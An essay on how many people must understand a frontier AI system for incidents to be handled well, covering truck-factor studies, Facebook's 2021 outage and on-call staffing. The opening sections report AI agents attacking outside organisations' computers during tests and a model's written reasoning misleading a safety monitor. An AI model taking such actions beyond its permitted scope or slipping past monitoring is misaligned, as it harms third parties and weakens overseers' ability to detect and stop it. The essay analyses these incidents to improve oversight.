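# How many people need to understand a frontier AI system for incidents to be handled well

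## What it means to understand a frontier system, and what an incident demands

A frontier AI system is a leading AI model together with the software that trains, tests, serves and monitors it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such systems. Occasionally one of these systems has an incident, meaning that it causes or threatens harm, or behaves in a way its developer did not intend and must respond to. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a coding test.

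Once an incident begins, somebody has to notice it, work out what is going on, have the authority to stop it and tell the people it affects. All of this takes knowledge, which is a reason to spread it widely, because the people who have it may be asleep, on holiday or working elsewhere. But a developer also has secrets worth stealing, and every extra person who knows them might leak them or have their account taken over by an attacker. How many people need to understand a frontier system for its developer to handle incidents well?

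How many people need to understand a frontier AI system depends on what "understand" means. If it means being able to explain, step by step, how the model arrived at a given output, then no one understands any frontier model. Everyone in the company could meet a looser definition, such as knowing whom to call when a test machine starts sending traffic somewhere unusual.

"Handled well" is also hard to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident in laws and public databases and finds that they disagree about near misses. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody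 has yet been harmed. The wider view is better here, because a company that counts only realised harm will look competent as long as it is lucky. On that view, a developer handles an incident well if someone notices it while there is still time to limit the damage, someone with authority stops it from spreading, the people affected hear in time to protect themselves, and the developer learns enough to make a repeat less likely, even without a complete explanation of the model.

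### The parts of the system and who knows them

Hardly anyone works on the whole of a frontier system. The division of labour differs from company to company, but it usually looks something like this:

| Part | What it is | Who usually knows it well |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the trained model; whoever holds them can run it | A small group of infrastructure and security staff, who control access |
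| Training runs | The data, practice tasks and scoring rules that produce the weights | Training researchers, each for their own portion |
| Test environments | Simulated tasks and networks for trying out a model | Evaluation staff, and often an outside firm that built the environment |
| Serving software | The programs that deliver the model to users, with its standing instructions, tools and permissions | Infrastructure and product engineers |
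| Monitoring | Filters on the model's inputs and outputs, alerts, searches through old transcripts | Safety and security staff |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security, has a longer list of what a response team must treat as part of an incident in critical infrastructure. The list includes decision authority as well as technical items such as the sources a model retrieves text from.

Incidents tend to cross these boundaries. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them open to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's released products. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic attributed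 the access to the misconfiguration. Its fuller assessment in September agreed that isolated environments would have prevented the incidents, but also faulted the models for disregarding or misreading evidence that they were on the real internet. Someone who understood only the network or only the models might have missed one of these problems.

### Four kinds of understanding

People who say they understand a frontier system may mean any of four things, and understanding it in one of these senses does not imply understanding it in the others.

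Understanding a frontier system may mean knowing what the model's billions of learned numbers do and how together they produce an answer. Nobody fully understands any frontier model in this sense. Engineers write the training program, but the model's behaviour emerges from the training, and Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research told Axios that "you're sort of growing it". Interpretability is the field that tries to read a model's inner workings, and for years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at a full account of them. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that such an account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to pay off within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*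 as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argued that individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a network, are far more legible than the field had believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, roughly 90% of the units counted had one main job, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata offers the new claim as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the figures hold up, knowing what nearly every neuron does is not enough to explain why a model kept attacking a server twenty hours into a test. Partial tools can still be useful. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's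 staff used one that translates internal activity into text, and traced the model's unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data. Lindsey reports that such tools now feed into Anthropic's monitoring but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Knowledge of the surrounding software is more ordinary. It covers which machines can reach which networks, which passwords an agent can use, where the logs are and how to restore the previous version. Engineers wrote this software, so other engineers can read it, document it and teach it. When few people have this knowledge, it is usually because the company has not shared it more widely.

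Another kind of knowledge is how the model tends to behave, which staff learn by running tests and reading transcripts. It lets them predict the model's behavior without being able to explain it. After its incidents, Anthropic built a test with no solution inside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%. Anyone supervising such a model would want to know these rates and could act on them without knowing what causes them. But this kind of knowledge covers only the situations somebody thought to test. Nobody had these rates before the incidents because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

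The last kind of understanding is knowing who holds the decision rights, meaning the stated authority to pause, shut down or restore a system. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. A company can settle the matter in writing, but some have written only vague rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down the incident procedures of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, for hedged wording. xAI writes that if it determines that letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". An engineer who sees something alarming at night cannot tell from this wording whether engineers have the authority to shut the system down.

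### What each stage of an incident needs

Security staff have long divided incidents into stages. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers detection, response and recovery, along with containment, notification and lessons learned. For frontier systems, six stages are enough: notice, diagnose, decide, contain, notify and learn. They overlap and can occur in a different order.

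Noticing an incident takes broad, shallow knowledge. A person has to know what normal looks like, which departures from it matter, and how to escalate a warning to someone with more expertise or authority. Automated monitors do much of the watching, but Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Misbehaving models are only one kind of production incident, so the figure applies loosely here. Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner firms and users, so that no one organisation sees them all. Searchers also need to know where to look. Anthropic's first sweep covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of other tests in which Claude also had access,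 and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators.

The limits of interpretability make incidents hard to diagnose. In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September the company had withdrawn this interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

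Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Staff also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Examining the network's internals gave only weak support for the view that the model's statements differed from its internal state, and a search of the training data found no single root cause. One monitor Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was a simulation. Reading that reasoning may become even less useful, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is,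 Lindsey notes, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

So diagnosis requires a few people with deep knowledge, permission to rerun the model and, often, access to details of how it was made. It also takes time. The revised account came about six weeks after the first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers a separate set of attacks, appeared eleven weeks after the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported them.

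The decision whether to shut the system down has to be made quickly. The person deciding needs the authority to do it, a rough idea of what harm a shutdown would do, and a rough idea of what might happen without one. Someone with all three has to be reachable at any hour, by rota, to respond to alerts.

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone fully knows the cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes about catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control, and separates containing the system from removing the threat. Lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. The distinction is just as useful for smaller incidents. Disconnecting a test network ends an attack even if nobody knows why the model launched it, but reconnecting the same model a day later risks another. To contain an incident,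 a responder (a person assigned to investigate and act on it) needs a procedure, permission to carry it out, and some practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds existing incident response models poorly suited to frontier AI and recommends written playbooks for each role, along with exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model.

Developers have legal as well as moral reasons to give notice of an incident quickly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Anthropic's diagnosis took far longer than any of these limits. Whoever writes the notice will therefore usually understand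 the incident only partly, and above all needs to know whom the system affected, what it did to them and which explanations are still guesses.

Learning takes the longest. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations used to finish with most incidents in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise sharing lessons as soon as somebody identifies them. Learning also depends on records, because even experts cannot recover logs, or a note of who approved which change, if nobody kept them.

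### Hazard knowledge and protected secrets

Much of the knowledge needed in the early stages is hazard knowledge, which covers how a system can go wrong, what the signs are and how to stop it. This is different from protected secrets, such as model weights and training methods, which would help a rival or an attacker if stolen.

Suppose a lab learns that one of its models tends to look for a way out of a test network when it cannot finish a task inside it. The sign is a connection to an unfamiliar outside address, and the remedy is to cut the network off and call the person on call. The lab could put all this information on a card and give it to every engineer, contractor and night-shift operator who works near the tests, and the card would not help a competitor build the model.

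Hazard knowledge cannot always be cleanly separated from the knowledge a developer needs to protect. A list of the attacks that a lab's monitors miss is hazard knowledge, but it would be very useful to an attacker. Diagnosis can also require protected information. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in training data going back to its Claude 4 models, which is the kind of material a developer guards most closely. Sharing hazard knowledge widely to help people notice and contain incidents is therefore easy, but sharing what they need to find the causes is much harder.

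Key-person risk is the risk that an organisation cannot function if one or a few particular people are absent. Software engineers measure something close to it with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. Reducing key-person risk means sharing information with more people, which conflicts with need-to-know, the security rule that people receive only the information they need for their own task. Managers applying this rule must also decide in advance what each task requires, but an incident can give someone a new task at any hour.

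## Measuring concentrated knowledge in open-source projects

In 1994 a NIST employee posted a fake news item to the mailing list of Python, then a young programming language, announcing the unexpected death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story and proposes a way to compute the truck factor automatically from a project's history. Open-source projects suit this method because anyone can read their code and the record of who changed it.

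### From a change history to a number

The record consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a name and a date. For every file, the program gives each developer who has worked on it a degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA (first authorship) is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC (acceptances) is the number that everyone else has made. Because of the logarithm, other people's changes lower a developer's score quickly at first and then more slowly. Creating a file adds about as much to the score as making seven later changes. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

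To count as an author of a file, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293, the constant in the formula, so the points they gain from creating and changing the file must at least equal the points they lose to other people's changes. The score must also be more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and has made five changes to it, Ben has made ten and Chloe one. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Chloe 2.57, so only Ana and Ben are authors.

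The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It keeps removing people in this way until more than half the files have none. The number of people removed is the truck factor. Here is a project with ten files and four developers:

| Developer | Author of files |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chloe | 8, 9 |
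| Dan | 10 |

The program removes Ana first, which leaves files 1, 2 and 3 with no author. It removes Ben next, and files 4 to 7 lose their last author. Only three of the ten files (8, 9 and 10) still have one, which is fewer than half, so the program stops with a truck factor of 2.

Dan hardly affects this result. If file 10 were the only script that could shut the system down, losing him would be very serious, but the truck factor would still be 2 because the calculation treats all files as equally important. Several developers complained about this when the researchers asked for their views. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes a later tool that partly solves the problem by computing a separate truck factor for every folder and file, which would be 1 for file 10.

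### Do developers believe the estimates?

Avelino and colleagues ran their program on 133 popular systems on GitHub, a site where programmers host and share code. The truck factor was 1 for 45 of them and 2 for another 42, so if the estimates are right, 65% of the systems would be in serious trouble after losing one or two people. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest truck factor, 57.

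To check the estimates, the researchers asked the projects' own developers, and kept the answers for 62 systems where at least one of the ten biggest contributors had replied. For 49 of these (79%), developers agreed or partly agreed that the program had found the main developers. They were about evenly split on whether losing those people would cause trouble. Developers of 24 systems (39%) agreed that it would, those of six (10%) partly agreed, those of 27 (43%) disagreed, and the rest gave no clear answer. For 21 of the 27 systems where developers disagreed, they said that somebody else could take over.

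The truck factor also depends heavily on how it is measured. The figure for Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers left out its thousands of small installation recipes. The web framework Ruby on Rails had a truck factor of 9 in the 2016 study, but Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, put it at 455 using a newer formula that includes lines added, file size and the time since a developer's last change. Rails changed in the intervening years, but most of the difference presumably comes from the method. For this reason, I would not read much into an absolute truck factor, though comparing parts of one project under one method seems reasonable.

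### Projects that lost all their key developers

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined whether new developers take over when all of a project's key developers leave. It computed yearly truck factors for 1,932 popular GitHub projects and counted a developer as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. In 315 projects (16%), all the key developers had left. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person later did enough work to become a key developer. In 86% of the survivors, only one new person did so.

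Some developers said that somebody else could take over, but this happens less than half the time. The researchers read the descriptions of the 187 projects that did not recover and found only one described as complete, though others may also have been finished.

Having many contributors did not seem to help projects survive the loss of their key people. The surviving projects had a median of 32 developers at the time of the loss, and the others had 47. The difference is statistically small, and the survivors were also younger, so these figures don't show that extra contributors do harm. But many people who have each changed a few lines are evidently a poor substitute for one person willing and able to take charge.

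The researchers also surveyed people who had taken over projects, and 33 replied. More than half of those who gave reasons for taking over were using the software themselves. Five said they had struggled to get permission to change the main repository (the official copy of the code), mostly because the people who could grant it had gone. This problem would be far worse in an incident, where an engineer may understand what is wrong but be unable to log in to the machine they need to stop.

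### Knowledge that leaves no commits

Some of the people who know a project best rarely write code for it. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a senior engineer who reviews other people's code and takes part in discussions but hardly commits anything. This engineer may know more about the project than anyone else, but a program that analyzes only commits will not list them among the key people. In the paper's survey of 269 engineers about how knowledge arises and spreads in a project, commits came first, followed by code reviews and then issue trackers.

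The researchers therefore added reviews and meetings to the calculation and made credit fade, halving about every five months. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, this reduced the average error, measured against the engineers' own estimates, from 5.80 people to 5.46. The gain was very small, partly because there was little review data. An average error of more than five people is also large for a measure that is one or two for most open-source projects.

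The engineers also disagreed with the usual stopping rule. Most thought a project would be in trouble before 20% of its files had lost all their authors. By that standard, the truck factor in the example above is 1, because losing Ana alone leaves three of the ten files without an author.

The researchers use the term "code red" when a crucial part of a project depends on too few people and work stalls if they are ill or on holiday. This problem resembles an incident more closely than a resignation does. Nine of the 12 engineers the researchers interviewed had worked on such a project. Survey respondents rated code red the second most important of seven common problems in joint development, just behind the truck factor.

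### Months and minutes

The truck factor concerns people who leave for good and whether a project survives the following months or years. Even among the projects that recovered in the 2019 study, about a third took more than a year to find a new key developer. During an incident, somebody has to act within minutes, so a key developer on a long flight is as unavailable as one who has resigned. If a project's two key developers sleep at the same hours, nobody is available for a third of every day. This is why companies that run large online services put engineers on call.

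The truck factor can also make a project look more fragile than it is, because responders may need only a written procedure to contain an incident. In the 2016 survey, developers named documentation more than twice as often as any other way to reduce the impact of losing key people. A team may well handle an incident better with good instructions and a truck factor of 1 than with no instructions and a truck factor of 5.

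For a frontier system, the truck factor is a rough measure of knowledge about the surrounding software only. Commits do not show who knows how the model tends to behave or who is authorized to pause it.

The idea of removing people and seeing what is left does carry over. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a manager untick contributors and see which parts of a project are then at risk. An AI company could do the same with the tasks in an incident instead of files. It would list who could read the logs, cut off the network or approve a shutdown at three in the morning, and then take people off the list. The stopping rule would have to be much stricter, because one task that nobody can do may be enough to let the incident spread. If file 10 is the shutdown script, the ten-file project has a truck factor of 1 under this rule, and Dan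 is the person who matters most.

### When the author did not write the code

All these calculations assume that people understand the code they commit. This was roughly true for most of the history of programming, because it was hard to write code without thinking about it. Now an AI agent can write a whole module, and the record may name the person who accepted it as its author. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that this makes the truck factor meaningless for such code. The commit looks the same whether the person who accepted the code understands all of it or none of it. Wheeler adds that reweighting commits can't fix this, because the record never contained the missing information.

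The record can also mislead in the opposite direction. Klimov and colleagues remove accounts that GitHub labels as bots before they calculate anything. Files written by an agent may therefore have no recorded author if it commits under a bot account, while files it commits under an engineer's account are credited to that engineer, who may never have read them.

Wheeler's paper is an argument without new data, but there is now some experimental evidence. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by hand and another with a chatbot's help. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked participants to find them, along with errors in a third program they had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80%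 in code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimate that finding an error took 32.5 seconds in handwritten code, 41.6 seconds in chatbot-assisted code and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code.

These results suggest that Wheeler goes too far. People who had worked with the chatbot understood the resulting code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's, so authorship of AI-assisted code is still some evidence of understanding. However, the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Each task involved a single short function that had to pass a set of tests, and participants looked for the errors in the same session. The chatbot ran on a fairly small model that could not do the whole task alone. Several participants said they expected a bigger gap on bigger tasks.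 An engineer who accepted a thousand lines from an agent months ago probably understands them more as they would a stranger's code than their own.

How much people learn when working with AI seems to depend heavily on how they use it. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill needed in an incident. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, also covers one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's later scores on a test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer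 had access to it. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people, but Anthropic's trial found a similar pattern.

When AI agents write and repair code, there may be no person involved who learns how it works. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 changes that agents had made to popular open-source projects, and cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes have no recorded human review. The odds that a change would need a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans in the same projects. When an agent's change did need fixing, the same agent supplied the fix 69.6% of the time. Most changes had no confirmed need for a fix, and the data end in July 2025, so today's agents may well do better. But repairing faults is one of the main ways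 engineers learn a system, and here agents made most of the repairs to their own changes. If an incident forces a company to pause a model that wrote and maintained the software around it, the engineers who take over may be reading that code for the first time.

Cury and Avelino (2025) estimated how much AI-generated code would change truck factors. They looked at code files whose developers had linked to the ChatGPT conversations behind them, and found that on average 39% of the code came directly from ChatGPT. They then took 24 well-known projects and subtracted 39% of each developer's added lines in between 10% and 50% of that developer's files. Of the 120 truck factors they recalculated, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, by a median of two people. This simulation assumes that people learn nothing from lines they copy, which the experiment by Oertel and colleagues contradicts. But it does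 show that even modest use of AI could make the usual truck factor estimates too high.

Another way to measure knowledge is to ask people. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommends a quarterly audit that identifies frequently changed files, checks which ones AI wrote, and tests "whether two engineers can explain each one". *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, finds that reviewers increasingly want anyone submitting AI-written changes to state that they can explain and maintain the code. Such a statement takes little effort to make, and the survey did not track what happened to the code later. Wheeler prefers to test whether engineers can predict what the system will do with new inputs or find where a given change belongs, but concedes that people can learn to pass such tests without understanding much.

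Wheeler also predicts that incident responses will be slow and botched in systems with healthy truck factors but poor understanding. Nobody can check this properly yet, because no one has a good way to measure understanding across a whole team. A practice incident in which the usual experts stay silent would test that understanding, though crudely.

### Key people at AI companies

Outsiders cannot compute a truck factor for a frontier AI company, because its commit history is private, but they can see when prominent people leave. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, lost two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI at the same time. Zoph had been chief technology officer, and Murati immediately gave the post to Soumith Chintala. Replacing what someone knew can take much longer than filling their post, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that knowledge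 others at the company shared.

The case does show that key people may leave together. Colleagues who have worked closely for years often have the same friends and get the same job offers, so a company that treats resignations as independent events will underestimate the chance of losing everyone who understands some part of its system.

One person has guessed that only about 100 people can build a leading model. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't measure how many people can handle an incident. Some of those 100 might be badly needed to diagnose the problem, but containing it takes far less knowledge.

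Experts who leave can sometimes still help, but engineers told Jabrayilzade et al. that former colleagues tend to explain things too abstractly to be of much use. One engineer said that getting a project back on track had taken six person-months. An expert who has gone to a competitor may not be free to answer questions.

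## Facebook's 2021 outage and how large software teams staff for emergencies

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The company had engineers who knew how to restore the services, but many could not access the machines.

The next day the company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, published an explanation that traced the outage to its backbone, the fibre-optic network that joins its data centres (Facebook, 2021). Engineers often take part of the backbone offline for repairs. During one of these jobs, somebody issued a command meant to check the available capacity, and it disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands and stops dangerous ones, but a bug let this one through. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

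A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for DNS, the internet's address book, which turns a name like facebook.com into a numerical address. If a DNS server loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but that day every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers stopped advertising their locations, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still working.

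Facebook's own staff relied on the same DNS, so many of the programs they would have used to investigate the outage stopped working. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, also failed, and the company had to send engineers to the data centres in person. Facebook had deliberately made these buildings hard to enter and had chosen routers that are hard to alter even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time, after which the engineers confirmed the cause and reconnected the backbone.

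### Knowledge in one place, access in another

Facebook did not explain how it had divided knowledge and access among its staff. The evidence is second-hand, though it fits the official account. A source who had spoken to someone working on the recovery told Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, that the faulty update had blocked employees, most of whom were working remotely, from reversing it. The source added that the people who could get into the buildings couldn't use the internal tools.

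An anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work at Facebook wrote that some people had physical access to the routers, others knew how to log in to them, and others knew what to do once logged in. The difficulty, according to the post, which survives in a mailing-list thread, *Facebook Down* (2021), was "getting all that knowledge unified". The user added that the data centres had fewer staff than usual because of the pandemic. Nobody has confirmed the user's identity. Other details are disputed. Employees told a New York Times reporter that their badges no longer opened the doors, but SFist (2021) found people on message boards who also claimed to work at Facebook and said their badges were fine.

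If the Reddit post is right, Facebook could have learned very little about its readiness by counting experts. Suppose 30 people know the repair, another 30 can enter the building and another 30 have the passwords. None of the 90 can fix the router alone. On a normal day this hardly matters, because an engineer at home can talk a technician through the job. But Facebook's email and chat were down too, so even arranging that conversation was harder than usual. None of these accounts mentions a dispute about who had the authority to order the repair. People lacked permission to enter a room or log in to a machine, which is also a kind of authority, and a manager's approval over the phone would not have given them a working password.

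In a comment under the Krebs article, someone signing as Bill Woodcock explained how such a split can arise. The article itself quotes a Bill Woodcock who is executive director of Packet Clearing House, an internet infrastructure organisation. The commenter argued that automation now lets two to four senior engineers run thousands of routers, while junior staff install the equipment and never learn how the network works. This is an outsider's view of the whole industry, but it would explain why the people nearest the routers could not repair them.

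Facebook concluded that its security measures had slowed the repair but were worth the delay, since they protect the company every day and an outage like this one should be rare. That seems reasonable when the main harm is that people can't use a website. It is less obviously right when a system keeps doing damage while the responders are locked out. A company could restrict access without having to send people across the country if it kept a few people near each site who have the access, the passwords and the knowledge, and checked regularly that they can work without the main network. Facebook therefore needed at least one such person or group within reach of each critical site.

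Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers had long practised for this in "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and they brought the services back without another major failure. But they had never practised losing the entire backbone, and restoring it took hours.

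### Why a rota needs eight people

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, contains the best-known calculation of how many engineers a round-the-clock rota needs. Site reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running. Google wants them to spend at least half their time on engineering projects, such as automating their own routine tasks, no more than a quarter on call, and up to another quarter on other routine operations.

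Google assumes that two engineers are on call at any moment, a primary and a secondary. In some teams the secondary answers alerts that the primary misses, and in others the secondary takes the less urgent work. The smallest possible team is then:

people on call at once ÷ largest share of time each may be on call = 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8

With week-long shifts, each of the eight engineers is on call one week in four, which is the limit. If one resigns, the other seven are each on call 29% of the time, which is over the limit.

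The answer depends heavily on the 25% rule, which is a management choice. A company willing to have people on call half the time could get by with four until they burned out. *Debugging SRE #2*, an engineer's post on alienchow.dev, recommends six as a minimum and eight as comfortable, but criticizes Google's book for giving no data to support its number. Two related teams can also act as each other's secondary. Each team then supplies only one person at a time, so the 25% rule gives four per team, but those people have to know enough about the other team's system to be useful.

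Eight engineers at one site still have to work nights. Google prefers to split larger teams between two sites in different time zones, so that each covers its own daytime, and it gives six engineers per site, or twelve in all, as a reasonable minimum. The 25% rule alone would require only four per site, if each site covers twelve hours a day with two people on call. The extra two are presumably there because Google also wants each site to have a "critical mass" of engineers. Working across two sites also takes more communication.

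Engineers are on call all night because they have to respond quickly. Google's usual response time is five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so an expert who is an hour from a laptop can't respond in time. Google also estimates that an average incident takes six hours of work, including finding the cause, fixing bugs and writing a report, which limits an engineer to two per twelve-hour shift. A system with more incidents than that needs more people or, preferably, fewer faults.

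The chapter also implies a maximum team size. Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system and discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks, so Google wants everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two people on call at a time in week-long shifts, a 13-week quarter has 26 shifts, enough for 13 people to have two each or 26 people to have one. Somewhere above that range, additional engineers would be on the rota but out of practice. Google partly makes up for this with "Wheel of Misfortune" exercises, in which a team works through a made-up emergency, and an annual company-wide disaster drill.

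These limits apply to one team looking after systems that all its members can understand. In a Google podcast, *Embracing Complexity with Christina Schulman & Dr. Laura Maguire*, Google's engineers call it "mitosis" when a team has become responsible for too much and the company splits it in two. Deciding where to split is hard, according to the podcast, and so is making sure people understand what they are now working on. A larger system therefore needs more rotas rather than a bigger one. Even a single service usually relies on more than eight people, because the developers who wrote the software have their own round-the-clock rota to which the first team can escalate. An AI company could start with the same arithmetic, though diagnosing a model's behaviour can take weeks rather than six hours.

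### Who does what in an incident team

The two people on call may be enough to handle a small incident. Google's engineers move to a formal procedure when several teams must get involved, or when nobody can say how long the problem might last even after some investigation. Many software companies use a version of the Incident Command System, borrowed from disaster and emergency services.

Maguire (2023), in slides for engineers, shows the usual team: an incident commander, an operations lead, a communications lead, a planning lead, and the responders. The commander decides what to do and who does it. The operations lead directs the people changing the system, so that two of them don't make conflicting repairs. The communications lead tells users and managers what is happening. The planning lead thinks about what comes next, such as who will take over when the first shift is exhausted. In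 a small team, one person may do several of these jobs.

Only some of these people need deep technical knowledge. A communications lead can learn from the responders how the repair is going. A commander can work from a rough picture of the system if they have the authority to accept losses, such as cutting off one customer to keep the service running for everyone else. Maguire points out in *An Organizational Response to Incidents* that companies put a lot of effort into selecting and training commanders, even though most participants are "followers" who carry out the commander's directions. Training more commanders does little to help a company if its responders have never worked together.

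### Everyone has a different picture of the system

Eight engineers can fill an on-call rota, but even together they may not know how their system works. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents their companies had handled. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes what they found.

Engineers see a running system only through text and graphs on a screen, and they infer the rest from a mental model, their picture of the parts and how they interact. Each engineer's model is different because each has worked on different parts, and every model is incomplete and goes out of date as colleagues change the software. The group's summary of this, called Woods' theorem after David Woods of Ohio State, is that the more complex a system becomes, the less accurate any one person's model of it can be. The theorem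 is a generalisation from experience, and nobody has proved it.

One of the three incidents began when engineers tried to set up a single test server. The version of Apache (a program that serves web pages) in their software store didn't work with a new application, so they changed the installation instructions to fetch the latest version. They believed this would affect only the test server, but an automatic process that checked for new instructions every ten minutes began to install the new Apache on several hundred working servers, where it failed to start. The site stayed up partly because the update process was broken on a few servers, which therefore kept the old version.

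Participants in all three incidents were similarly surprised, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." None of them had the complete picture at the start. They pieced together fragments, tested guesses, rejected most of those guesses and corrected their mental models as they went. One participant said "our skill is in being able to update our model".

This is a reason not to rely on one expert, however good. It also means a second expert helps most when they understand the system differently from the first. If twenty engineers all believe that a change to one server can't affect the others, asking the twentieth won't help. SNAFUcatchers do not give a minimum number, and one could not be worked out from their evidence. The companies chose the incidents themselves, and in each case the staff had prevented a full outage, so there were no failed responses for comparison.

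The incidents also show that Facebook's trouble with its tools was not unusual. SNAFUcatchers use the term "strange loop" for cases where the means of repairing a system depend on that system. In the Apache incident, the engineers lost monitoring tools that ran on Apache. In another incident, the team normally used the failed service to change its software, but it had already arranged a fallback and used that.

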